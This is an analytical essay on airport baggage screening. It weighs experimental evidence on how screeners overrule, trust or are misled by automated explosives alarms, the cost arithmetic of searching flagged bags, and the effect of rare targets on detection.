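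When electronics were taken out of the bags, screeners with the machine found significantly more bombs than those without it, but they also raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Huegli and colleagues conclude that the machine helped only when electronics were out. The experiment can't quite show that, because every group that screened bags with electronics inside had a machine. Screeners working alone might have found far fewer than 39% of the bombs in those bags.

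Screeners could still tell correct alarms from false ones in packed bags, with an average $d'$ of about 1.3 for alarmed images in both conditions. Most of the change was in the decision criterion $c$, which rose from about 0.5 to 0.8, so screeners became more reluctant to call a bag suspicious. (With $d_a$, the measure that Sterchi prefers, their ability does fall, from about 1.1 to 0.9.) The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because an airport can change screeners' willingness to send bags on with an instruction, while improving their ability to recognize explosives takes training or a better scanner.

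The test's design probably encouraged screeners to discount the frames. The researchers put all 34 false alarms on the 48 harmless images that contained an electronic device, so 71% of these images had a frame, compared with 75% of the images with a bomb. Once a screener had noticed a device and seen no gun or knife, the frame added almost no information. At an airport, many false alarms fall on food and cosmetics instead, so screeners might give more weight to a frame around a laptop. Even so, about a quarter of the framed images in the test contained a bomb, which is a good reason to search every framed bag.

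Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the machine missed: 60% when electronics were taken out of the bags and 82% when they were left in. Huegli and colleagues think screeners relied too much on the absence of an alarm. That is plausible, but each screener saw only four such images. The bombs may also simply have been hard to see, and the paper doesn't report how well the group without a machine did on them.

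Distrust doesn't seem to explain the overruling. Among the 59 screeners who completed a questionnaire about their trust in the machine, those who trusted it more were no more likely to follow its correct alarms. The correlation was slightly negative ($r = -0.22$), but with so few people it could easily be due to chance.

### An experiment in which screeners did well

In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners found 90 to 93% of the bombs with help from a machine that flagged 75% of them. The researchers analysed results from 99 screeners, who each saw 534 images. A complete bomb appeared in 64 of the images, and the machine raised a correct alarm on 48 of those. It also raised 32 false alarms, so 60% of its alarms were correct.

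These hit rates put a limit on the overruling. Even if screeners found all 16 bombs that the machine missed, they must have accepted at least 87 to 91% of the correct alarms. The table puts the three experiments side by side, with this kind of upper limit where no direct figure is available:

| Threat | Share of alarms that were correct | Correct alarms overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Complete bombs (2025) | 60% | at most 9–13% |
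| Complete bombs, sensitive machine (2020) | 30% | at most 24% |
| Bombs in electronics, taken out (2022) | 26% | 42% |
| Bare explosive, sensitive machine (2020) | 30% | about 50% |
| Bombs in electronics, left in (2022) | 26% | 54% |

In the last four rows, the share of alarms that are correct is nearly constant, yet the rate at which screeners overrule correct alarms more than doubles. False alarms can't account for that, so how easily screeners can recognize the explosive by eye probably explains much of the difference. The top row differs from the others in both respects, and the researchers also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which improved the average.

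Supporters of on-screen resolution can fairly cite the 2025 result. Letting screeners judge alarms would do little harm if attackers carried only complete bombs with recognisable parts, but a screener doesn't know in advance whether an alarm comes from such a bomb.

### Why dismissing an alarm looks reasonable

In the 2022 experiment, screeners who saw electronics in trays were right about alarms roughly 79% of the time. Dismissing all 46 alarms would have been right 34 times, or 74%, and sending every alarmed image to a search would have been right only 26% of the time. These percentages count a needless search and a missed bomb as equally bad. The screeners caught about seven of the 12 flagged bombs, while searching every time would have caught all 12 and dismissing every alarm would have caught none.

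Experience at a checkpoint also encourages screeners to dismiss alarms. In the earlier example of an airport where one bag in a million contains a bomb, one alarm in 120,000 is correct. A screener there who views 250,000 bags a year would see about 22,500 alarms and wait about five years for a correct one. Real bombs must be much rarer than that, since airlines carry billions of passengers a year. When a screener sends a harmless bag to the search table, the screener learns within minutes that it was harmless, and the owner is annoyed. Apart from threat image projection and covert tests, the job gives screeners almost no examples of wrongly dismissed alarms.

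A better rule weighs the costs. If a search costs $s$ and a missed bomb costs $L$, searching an alarmed bag is worthwhile when

$$\text{PPV} \times L > s.$$

This assumes that the search finds the bomb. If it sometimes doesn't, $L$ has to be multiplied by the chance that it does.

Searching a bag after every alarm can be worthwhile even if almost all alarms are false. Suppose a search costs €5, including the passenger's time, and a bomb on an aircraft costs €2 billion. Searching is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 400 million is correct. With one bomb per million bags, the expected benefit of each search is nearly €17,000. With one bomb per billion bags, it is about €17, still more than the cost of the search.

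A defender of on-screen resolution will object that the screener has looked at the image, so the chance that matters is the one that remains after the screener has dismissed the alarm. This is correct, and it makes the rule more demanding. If screeners dismiss a share $m$ of correct alarms and a share $q$ of false ones, the chance that a dismissed alarm was correct is

$$\frac{m \cdot \text{PPV}}{m \cdot \text{PPV} + q\,(1-\text{PPV})}.$$

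In the 2022 experiment, the chance that a bag with an alarm contained a bomb was about one in four before the screener looked. After the screener dismissed the alarm, it was about one in seven with electronics out and one in six with electronics in. At a realistic prevalence, where nearly every alarm is false, a dismissal multiplies the chance by $m/q$, which is $0.42/0.87 \approx 0.48$ with electronics out and 0.59 with electronics in. At one bomb per billion bags, the expected benefit of a search falls from €17 to €8 with electronics out or €10 with electronics in, and the bag is still worth searching.

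If screeners had better judgement and dismissed half of the false alarms but only one correct alarm in ten, as in the earlier example in favour of on-screen resolution, the benefit of searching a dismissed bag would fall to about €3, and letting the bag go would be the better choice. A long queue at the search table would also favour letting it go, because each extra search would delay everyone behind it and raise $s$ well above €5. On-screen resolution can be rational, but only where screeners are good at judging alarms and bombs are extremely rare, or where searches are very expensive.

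### Evidence from working airports

None of this shows how often screeners overrule correct alarms at work, and there is very little public evidence that does.

The most relevant European project is BEMOSA (Behavioural Modelling for Security in Airports), which the EU funded from 2009 to 2012. Its researchers observed, interviewed and surveyed staff at eight European airports. *Airport security decision making study*, a summary on the EU's research website CORDIS, reports that up to 40% of staff broke or ignored security rules and that staff judged 75% of potential security situations to be false alarms.

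The 75% is the share of security situations of all kinds, not specifically alarms on X-ray images, that staff believed were false alarms. Because it also doesn't record whether they were right, it can't be used as a rate of overruling correct alarms. Real threats are so rare that nearly all of those situations must have been false alarms, so staff who judged only three-quarters of them to be false were being cautious.

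In BEMOSA's *Study of European airports shows definite need to improve security decision making* (2011), 63% of security workers said they completely trusted security technologies, compared with 53% of airport employees. The project also found that staff often made decisions in groups, through informal networks, whereas the screeners in the simulators each decided alone. At a checkpoint, a colleague might persuade a doubtful screener to send a bag for further checks, or to let it through because the queue is long.

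American evidence is either older or secret. Stefani (1998), in *Aviation Security*, told Congress that the first certified scanners for checked baggage had false-alarm rates at airports up to 169% higher than the standard set in certification tests, which is a reason to expect lower PPVs in service than in those tests. Stefani also warned that operators might lose proficiency because airlines hardly used the machines. Ten of the eleven machines that auditors reviewed screened fewer than 200 bags a day. The testimony does not include how often operators overruled correct alarms.

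Covert tests come closer to measuring how often screeners overrule correct alarms, because the testers know that the bag contains a simulated threat. Roth, a former inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, told senators that the results of tests at eight airports were "disappointing and troubling" but could not discuss the specifics, which were classified. Secrecy has since tightened. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding from more recent checkpoint tests to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders.

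Even an unclassified failure rate wouldn't show how often screeners overrule correct alarms, because it would also include tests in which the machine raised no alarm or the officer at the search table missed the simulated bomb. Overruling is probably less common in Europe now than when BEMOSA ended, since the 2023 rules forbid it on new scanners, and CASRA reported in 2021 that most countries already sent bags that set off an alarm to a search automatically.

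### Whether a fixed instruction would help

For machines with a PPV below 0.5, CASRA recommends instructing screeners to send every bag with an explosives alarm to secondary screening. The threshold is useful as a warning sign, because below it a screener who wants to be right most of the time will lean towards dismissing alarms. But it is too high for deciding whether to search, because the cost rule justifies searches at PPVs millions of times lower.

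The instruction should work if the main problem is reluctance, as the 2022 figures suggest. But none of the three experiments compared screeners given the instruction with screeners left free to choose. CASRA relies instead on earlier research by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek on how people respond to alarms. The screeners in 2022 knew the machine's hit and false-alarm rates and still overruled about half of its correct alarms, so giving screeners this information isn't enough on its own.

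Some screeners would ignore the instruction too. BEMOSA's *Drunken Passengers Responsible for Most Emergency Incidents at European Airports* reports that more than a third of the staff the project interviewed admitted bending rules when they thought the situation called for it. The project's coordinator, Alan Kirschenbaum, told AviationPros that bending rules was not always bad but usually came from a lack of skill or training (*Research Shows Airport Workers Don't Trust Air Terminals Security Technologies*).

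The instruction would be a large improvement even if some screeners disobeyed it. If 40% of screeners ignored it and judged alarms as screeners did in 2022, while the rest always obeyed, 78 to 83% of correct alarms would lead to a search, instead of 46 to 58%. Supervisors could also check compliance by comparing the scanner's log of alarms with the record of searches. They can't do this under on-screen resolution, because screeners are allowed to dismiss alarms.

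The staffing needed to search every bag that triggers an alarm depends on the scanner. CASRA considers it feasible to search 5% of bags without extra staff, and calls 20% impractical. An airport whose old scanner flags close to 20% of bags would have to hire people, buy a better scanner or accept a less sensitive setting. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends CT scanners because they have lower false-alarm rates. It also instructs screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. That may help them find a knife elsewhere in the bag, but it can't replace an instruction to search the bag, because screeners could still overrule a correct explosives alarm.

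### What would settle the matter

Current evidence favors automated decisions over screener decisions for explosives alarms. Screeners overruled roughly half of the correct alarms on the threats that were hardest to see, and bags they cleared were still too likely to contain a bomb to justify skipping the search. Where an airport can't divert bags automatically, the next best option is a firm instruction to screeners to send bags that trigger an alarm for search. The case for automation is weaker if future screeners work with much clearer images, since all three experiments used multi-view scanners rather than CT.

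A trial at a working checkpoint could test this with equipment that many airports already have. Threat image projection could add the scanner's usual alarm frame to the projected bomb images that the scanner would have detected, and the airport could count how many of those frames screeners dismissed. It could then compare shifts in which screeners judged alarms on screen with shifts in which they had to send on every alarmed bag, and count the searches in each.

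The trial could be short. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2% of images contain a simulated explosive when threat image projection and covert tests are in use. At 1.5%, a lane with 300 bags an hour would produce about 340 correct alarms in 100 hours of screening, enough to estimate the share overruled to within about five percentage points. Differences between screeners would widen that margin somewhat. Flaws in the projected images would make some simulated bombs too easy to spot, so the trial would probably understate how often screeners overrule correct alarms.

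Airports have allowed more intrusive studies than a trial of overruling. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 22 screeners at an international airport viewed cabin bags for up to an hour at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The screeners' hit rate held steady until the workload became high, and then they worked faster and missed more threats. A trial of overruling should therefore include busy periods, when screeners have the strongest reason to dismiss an alarm and the search table has the least room for another bag.

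## Whether false alarms, misses or misplaced alarms do more harm

Lowering the cut-off on an explosives scanner reduces the number of bombs it misses but increases false alarms. It also increases misplaced alarms, or miscues, because some of the bags in which the scanner flags something harmless, such as cheese, also contain a knife.

If officers searched every bag with an alarm, the best cut-off would be a matter of arithmetic. For each bag, the machine compares how likely its score would be with a bomb inside and how likely it would be without one. It should raise an alarm when the ratio of the two exceeds

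$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{s}{L},$$

where $p$ is the prevalence of bombs, $s$ the cost of a search and $L$ the cost of a missed bomb. With bell curves of equal width, this puts the decision criterion at $c = \ln\beta / d'$.

With the earlier illustrative costs of €5 per search and €2 billion per bomb, and a machine with a $d'$ of 2.0, one bomb per billion bags gives a $\beta$ of 2.5 and a $c$ of about 0.46. The hit rate is then 71% and the false-alarm rate 7%. Real multi-view scanners perform similarly, though the match is partly luck because the costs are invented. At one bomb per million bags, the machine would flag about 98% of harmless bags under the same formula.

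The formula assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. If a screener can overrule the machine, the machine's mistakes also affect how the screener treats its correct alarms, so the best cut-off for the machine alone may be a bad one for the machine and screener together.

### Why the two errors might affect people differently

Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, proposed that how people respond to an alarm (compliance) is separate from how they respond when there is no alarm (reliance). False alarms should lower compliance, so people respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them. Misses should lower reliance, so people stop trusting the machine when it gives no alarm and check for themselves.

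There is a rational basis for keeping the two apart. Compliance should depend on the PPV, the chance that an alarm is correct. Reliance should depend on the chance that a bag without an alarm contains a bomb, which is

$$\frac{(1-H)\,p}{(1-H)\,p + (1-F)(1-p)}.$$

If one bag per million contains a bomb, and a machine has a 75% hit rate and a 9% false-alarm rate, the chance that an unflagged bag contains a bomb is about one in 3.6 million. Doubling the false-alarm rate halves the chance that a flagged bag contains a bomb (the PPV), but raises the risk in an unflagged bag only to one in 3.3 million. Raising the hit rate to 90% instead cuts that risk to one in 9.1 million and raises the PPV by only a fifth. False alarms would therefore hardly change how carefully a perfectly rational screener checks unflagged bags.

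### An experiment in which false alarms damaged both

The best-known evidence against this separation comes from a task unrelated to baggage. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the students had to press a key when its value left a safe range.

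The researchers divided the students into four groups. One worked without an aid, and each of the others heard a different voice alert, which was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Half of the 80 trials had a fault. Both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
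|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults with an alert | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms | – | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Students' sensitivity ($d'$) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a fault | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Agreement with correct alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |

As Meyer's theory predicts, students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid, but relied less on it when it was silent. False alarms slowed the response to correct alerts from 0.41 to 1.69 seconds. They also seemed to lower reliance on the aid's silence, because students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the ball badly even before any alert had sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that these students were watching the gauge when they should have left it to the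 aid.

A less damning explanation is that students glanced at the gauge early to prepare for an alert they expected. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start, and students knew that its alerts would need checking. The researchers considered a version of this idea but noted that any such preview did not make the students' decisions faster. When the aid stayed silent throughout a trial, students agreed with it about as often as students with the perfect aid agreed with theirs. At a checkpoint, where perhaps one bag in eleven sets off an alarm, screeners have much less reason to prepare for the next alarm.

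Lower reliance also has different consequences in the two settings. In the experiment, watching the gauge took attention away from the joystick. A screener who relies less on the machine looks harder at unflagged images, which is desirable while machines still miss bombs. If false alarms do lower reliance at a checkpoint, that could be useful, as long as the extra looking doesn't slow the lane too much.

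### Whether the difference holds for baggage

False alarms are easier to notice than misses, because a miss produces no alarm. Stephen Rice and Jason McCarley's *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011) therefore made the two errors equally noticeable in a simulated baggage task. Participants still made worse use of the aid prone to false alarms than of the one prone to misses. The difference shrank when the aid didn't present its alarms as explicit messages, so how an aid words its advice seems to matter as well as how often it is wrong.

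The result did not hold up well in a later study. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, again used simulated baggage and aids prone to either false alarms or misses. They also used a points system to make participants cautious, neutral or eager to report a target. Participants were quicker to report a target with the miss-prone aid, but false alarms and misses did not generally differ in their effects on speed or accuracy. McCarley is an author of all three papers, so the change in findings can't be attributed to rival research groups.

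False alarms can still make people less accurate with an aid than without one. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey gave participants an aid that was right 85% of the time and erred mostly through false alarms. Participants were more accurate without it. The task was fairly easy, so the aid could add little, and it made them more willing to call a bag suspicious. But people also fail to make full use of accurate aids. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, participants with an aid that was right 93% of the time did much worse than if they had combined its judgement with their own in the statistically best way.

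Which items an automated aid gets wrong may matter more than whether its errors are misses or false alarms. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with two experiments on target detection. When the aid made mistakes on trials that people found easy, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed it, and their overall performance suffered. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

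This is a problem for explosives detection, which measures material and doesn't take context into account. Many of its false alarms fall on things that a screener recognises at a glance. A screener who has cleared frames around cheese all morning may be too ready to clear one around a plain block of explosive. In the 2022 experiment with professional screeners, all the false alarms fell on electronic devices, which are less obviously harmless than cheese, so mistrust could be worse at a checkpoint than in the experiment. Madhavan and colleagues suggested telling people specifically what an aid is bad at. For an EDSCB, that would mean explaining that it flags cheese because of the cheese's density, and that these false alarms don't indicate how well it detects explosive.

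### The price of showing the location

An alarm can mark the suspicious object itself, which psychologists call a direct cue, or only indicate that the bag contains one, which they call an indirect cue. Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, compared the two by drawing a green circle around the suspected item or a green border around the whole image.

The circle generally worked better than the border. Participants' reliance on the circle more closely matched its reliability, and they benefited more when it was more reliable. Greater reliability made little difference with the border. Eye tracking showed that participants with the circle looked at the target for longer.

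A circle in the wrong place can draw the eye away from a threat, which a border around the whole image can't do because it doesn't mark a particular spot. In a related experiment from the same year, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students look for knives in greyscale images of bags. According to Huegli and colleagues, the direct cues helped, especially when they were reliable, but students missed most of the knives when the cue marked something else.

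The students had at least asked for the aid's help with knives. An EDSCB detects only explosives, but its frames appear on images that the screener must also search for guns and knives. Suppose one bag in 200 contains a prohibited item and the machine has a 9% false-alarm rate. Per million bags, it will put a frame in the wrong place on about 450 of the bags that contain such an item. If one bag in a million contains a bomb and the machine detects 75% of bombs, it will correctly frame 0.75 bombs per million bags. It therefore risks distracting the screener from 600 other prohibited items for each bomb it detects, which is a lot even though a bomb is far more dangerous than a pocket knife.

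### What misplaced alarms do to professional screeners

Huegli and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to measure this distraction. They tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had 15 seconds per image to look for complete bombs, guns and knives in colour images from two angles.

The simulated machine had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three conditions, which differed only in where the machine's 32 wrong frames fell:

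| Condition | Harmless images with a frame | Gun images with a misplaced frame | Knife images with a misplaced frame | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 of 406 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 of 406 | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 92% |
| Both | 16 of 406 | 8 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 90% |

The small differences in how many bombs screeners found could easily be due to chance. Following every correct alarm would have led screeners to only 75% of the bombs. They found more than that, so they must have found at least 60 to 72% of the bombs the machine missed. The machine's misses therefore did limited harm for complete bombs.

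The hit rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower among screeners in the two conditions with miscues than among those who saw only ordinary false alarms. Both differences were statistically significant ($p = 0.04$ for miscues only and $p = 0.02$ for the mixture). Huegli and colleagues give the hit rates for guns and knives only in a chart, but guns were clearly easier to find. Screeners in the mixed condition also found significantly fewer guns than those who saw only false alarms ($p = 0.02$), which does not quite fit the paper's conclusion that the harm was confined to items that are hard to find.

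The eight-point drop is an average over all 32 knife images, and most of it presumably came from the images with a frame. If the frame made no difference to the other images, the drop for each miscued knife was about 16 points in the miscues-only condition, where half of the knives had a miscue, and about 32 points in the mixed condition, where only a quarter did. So each miscue may have done twice as much harm when ordinary false alarms were mixed in.

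Huegli and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In the miscues-only condition, every wrong frame meant that there was a weapon elsewhere, and screeners could learn to look for it. In the mixed condition, only half of the wrong frames meant this, so they were a less reliable clue. At a checkpoint, few bags contain a weapon, so hardly any wrong frames would mean that there was one elsewhere. It is also possible that screeners in the mixed condition became worse at finding knives in general. The published analysis doesn't separate knife images with a frame from those without one, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

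The scoring may slightly exaggerate the danger, because screeners got credit for a knife only if they clicked on it. A screener who clicked on the frame instead was scored as missing the knife, though at a real checkpoint an officer would have searched the bag and might have found it.

A similar problem affects the finding that screeners complied less with wrong alarms in the miscues-only condition. The researchers take it as a sign that screeners recognised miscues and adapted. But the measure of compliance also required a click on the frame, so a screener who spotted the gun and clicked on it instead would have counted as not complying. Compliance could have been lower simply because screeners found the gun elsewhere in the image.

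### Why an explosives alarm can hide a knife

If the same rucksack has a frame around the cheese and a knife in the side pocket, the frame draws the screener's eye to the cheese. The screener examines its shape to see whether it is explosive, finds no wires, decides that it is cheese and feels finished. But the screener also needs to check for other threats, and has not yet looked properly at the side pocket.

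Psychologists have two explanations for why a marker on the wrong object can make screeners miss a real target. One is that the bright marker captures attention, which does the most harm when the target is hard to see. A screener may notice a gun even while attending to something else, but can easily overlook a blade seen from the side. The other is that people tend to stop searching once they have found something, especially if the remaining target looks different, as a knife does from cheese.

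Response times don't support either explanation over the other. Screeners took about the same time in all three conditions. If miscues had made them give up early, their times might have been shorter, but they could also have spent the same time looking in the wrong place. Huegli and colleagues recommend eye tracking, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

Warning screeners about the problem was not enough to prevent it. Before the test, the researchers told every screener that a frame might mark the wrong place while a gun or knife was elsewhere in the image, and then gave them 66 practice images with feedback. CASRA recommends a more specific instruction, to inspect the whole image after an alarm, but the experiment didn't test it.

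Research on medical images suggests that warning screeners about the software's fallibility may not reduce misses. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), some participants read instructions that stressed the software's fallibility, while others read instructions that stressed its benefits. Those who read about its fallibility raised fewer false alarms but missed just as many cancers. An instruction to search in a fixed order, such as the rest of the bag first and the framed area last, might work better because it tells screeners where to look.

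### How far results from students carry over

Miscues harm the performance of professionals as well as students, but apparently by less. Students in the experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan missed most of the knives when miscued, while professionals seem to have lost between 16 and 32 points. Training probably accounts for part of that gap, but the students also worked in greyscale, and colour makes prohibited items stand out. Their aid was also designed to detect knives, so a mark elsewhere gave them a reason to think the rest of the bag was safe, whereas a frame from an explosives detector gives no reason to think so.

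Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of misplaced marks. Huegli and colleagues cite studies of specialists reading breast scans in which such marks did even more harm than in their own experiment. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, screeners followed an imperfect aid more often than students did, which could make them more vulnerable to its mistakes. The screeners still located slightly more weapons with the aid than without it, even though some of its marks were miscues.

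The evidence on false alarms and misses applies less well to airport screening. Most of the student experiments used aids far more error-prone than a scanner, or targets far more common than bombs. In the 2020 experiment with professionals, screeners complied least with the machine that gave the most false alarms, but its low PPV alone could explain much of that. Nobody has shown that false alarms make professional screeners trust the machine less when it doesn't alarm.

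The 2025 experiment also can't show whether false alarms or misses do more harm, because the machine missed 16 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms in every condition. The researchers varied only which bags received the wrong alarms. Screeners accepted correct alarms equally often whether the wrong ones were on harmless bags or on bags with weapons.

### What this means for each arrangement

On-screen alarm resolution suffers most from misplaced alarms, because the screener who has just cleared the cheese can let the bag go. How much it suffers depends on how often a frame and a knife coincide. In the experiment, a quarter or half of the knife images had a misplaced frame. At a checkpoint, the share should be close to the machine's false-alarm rate:

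| Machine's false-alarm rate | Extra knives missed per 100, if a miscue costs 16 points | Extra knives missed per 100, if it costs 32 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 9% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 6.4 |

With a good scanner, this is a modest loss, much smaller than the share of correct explosives alarms that screeners overruled in the harder experiments. The loss could be larger in practice. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when weapons are rare, and a crowded bag is probably more likely both to set off a false alarm and to conceal a knife. Still, the case for abandoning on-screen resolution rests mainly on overruled alarms, and miscues alone would be a weak reason to do so.

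When bags that trigger an alarm are automatically sent to the search table, a misplaced alarm can still lead to the discovery of a real threat. If cheese triggers the alarm in a rucksack that also contains a knife, an officer who empties the rucksack will probably find the knife. But an officer who only wipes the cheese for traces of explosive will clear the alarm and hand back the rucksack with the knife still in it. European rules allow trace detection as the additional method, so the benefit depends on local practice. Airports that rely on wiping need screeners to inspect the rest of the image as carefully as before, even though screeners might naturally relax when they know a colleague is about to deal with the bag.

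This arrangement also lets the designer choose a lower cut-off. If screeners aren't allowed to dismiss explosives alarms, they can't get into the habit of doing so, and the main harm is the staff time that false alarms take up.

Under alarm-only viewing, misses do the most harm, because nobody looks at the bags in which they occur. Miscues do much less. In the earlier example, APIDS misses 750 prohibited items per million bags, and screeners see about 70 of them because of an explosives alarm. If miscues reduce detection by 16 to 32 percentage points, screeners would miss 11 to 22 more of those 70 items, compared with about 680 that pass unseen. In Europe, the 70 bags must go to further screening anyway.

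APIDS can also miscue screeners, for example by framing a hair dryer when a knife is elsewhere in the bag. This is closer to the situation in which the students did so badly, because the aid is supposed to find knives and hasn't marked one. European screeners may also clear such an alarm on screen. But good APIDS software would put a second frame around most of the knives that screeners now miss partly because of an explosives alarm. Whether screeners would pay enough attention to the second frame is an open question.

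### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would show professional screeners the same kinds of knife images with no frame and with a misplaced one, and report the results for each separately. With 100 screeners and 16 knives of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be under two percentage points if answers were independent, so a loss of 16 points would be easy to detect. Some screeners would judge the alarms on screen, and others would be told that every bag with an alarm goes to a search. If the second group missed more knives, an automated decision would need to be paired with a full hand search.

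The same experiment could test two simple remedies. One group would have to search the rest of the image before judging the frame. Another would see the frame only after a few seconds, once they had looked over the whole bag. To compare false alarms with misses, the researchers could also give screeners two machines with the same $d'$ but different cut-offs, and include bare explosive as well as complete bombs. The images should come from CT scanners, because rotating the bag on screen may reveal a knife that a flat image hides, or may only give the screener a better view of a harmless item in the frame.

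## Whether simulator results hold at a working checkpoint

In the three simulator experiments on overruled alarms, 4 to 12% of the images contained explosives. At a working checkpoint the share may be one in a million or far less, and most screeners will retire without seeing a real bomb. People search differently when their target is rare, so screeners may dismiss more correct alarms at work than in a simulator. That would make the case for an automated decision stronger than the experiments suggest. But screeners may also take alarms more seriously at work, because a mistake there could kill people, and that would make the case weaker.

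### What rarity does to an unaided searcher

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in cluttered images somewhat like those at a checkpoint. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons between rare and common targets from 29 publications. People searching for rare targets were less willing to say they had found one. Their decision criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect for psychology. Their ability to tell targets from other objects, $d'$, did not change reliably. People therefore seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence.

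Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that people looking for rare targets also answer "no" faster and look directly at fewer of the objects in each image. A screener can therefore miss a knife either by looking at it and deciding that it is harmless, or by clearing the bag before looking at it.

Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an account of a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Participants became too ready to report a target and raised more false alarms, but they did not give their very frequent "yes" answers any faster. A habit of answering quickly therefore can't explain the effect by itself.

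Some reluctance to report a rare thing is sensible. By the earlier formula for the best cut-off, a searcher with a $d'$ of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad should raise $c$ by about 2.3 standard deviations when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. The drop in hit rate from 93% to 70% in the 2005 experiment implies that the volunteers raised it by only about one standard deviation, less than the formula recommends. A screener who followed the same formula at one bomb per million bags would clear practically every bag, so it would be a very bad rule for an airport.

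The laboratory effect may be larger than the effect at a checkpoint. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift in studies in which participants learned after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Screeners rarely get this confirmation because nobody checks the bags they clear. They do learn that nearly every bag they send to a search was harmless, which could shift their decisions in the same direction.

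The pooled figure has other weaknesses. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which is a common sign that less striking results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the studies also set the low prevalence at 2 to 5%, which is close to the prevalence at a checkpoint with threat image projection but thousands of times higher than that of real bombs.

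Part of the effect may also come from pressing the wrong button rather than failing to see the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly press "no" can press it by mistake before they have taken in what they saw. At an airport, a screener who notices such a slip may still be able to stop the bag.

### Items that almost never appear

Studying extremely rare targets requires many searches. Mitroff and Biggs got them from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for prohibited items in bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game provided data from about 200 million trials. Of its 78 prohibited items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

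The resulting paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), describes a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection, in which each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the hit rate by about the same number of percentage points. The pattern has to flatten out eventually because a hit rate can't fall below zero, so it isn't a sound way to predict how many real bombs screeners would find.

Playing a phone game is also very different from working at a checkpoint. The players had nothing at stake, and some may not have known that an item they had hardly ever seen was prohibited. Screeners rarely see a real bomb, but they practise on images of bombs in training.

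The game does, however, separate how often one kind of item appears from how often prohibited items appear in general. Threat image projection raises the share of images that contain a threat, but only by adding items from its library. A screener who sees the same few dozen projected bombs all year may get very good at finding those but remain poor at finding a new one.

### Whether professionals are immune

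Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 125 newly trained American officers during their final evaluation. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers screened five sets of bags. Threats appeared in no more than 5% of bags in the first three sets and the last one, but in half of the bags in the fourth. The officers detected threats better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the last.

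That carry-over suggests that giving screeners a short burst of frequent threats with feedback could help. However, the last set also came after the most practice, which may explain part of the gain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to counter the effect, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only the bursts helped, and they also increased false alarms.

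More experienced screeners show the effect too. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports an experiment in which 71 European screeners each took two one-hour tests. In one test, an eighth of the bags contained a threat, and in the other, half did. Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate were lower when threats were rarer.

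The researchers had told the screeners the prevalence beforehand, but its effect on false alarms still grew during the first 20 minutes and then levelled off. Screeners apparently had to experience the prevalence before they fully adjusted to it. This matters for every simulator study, because within half an hour screeners have at least partly adapted their checkpoint habits to a test in which one image in ten or twenty contains a bomb.

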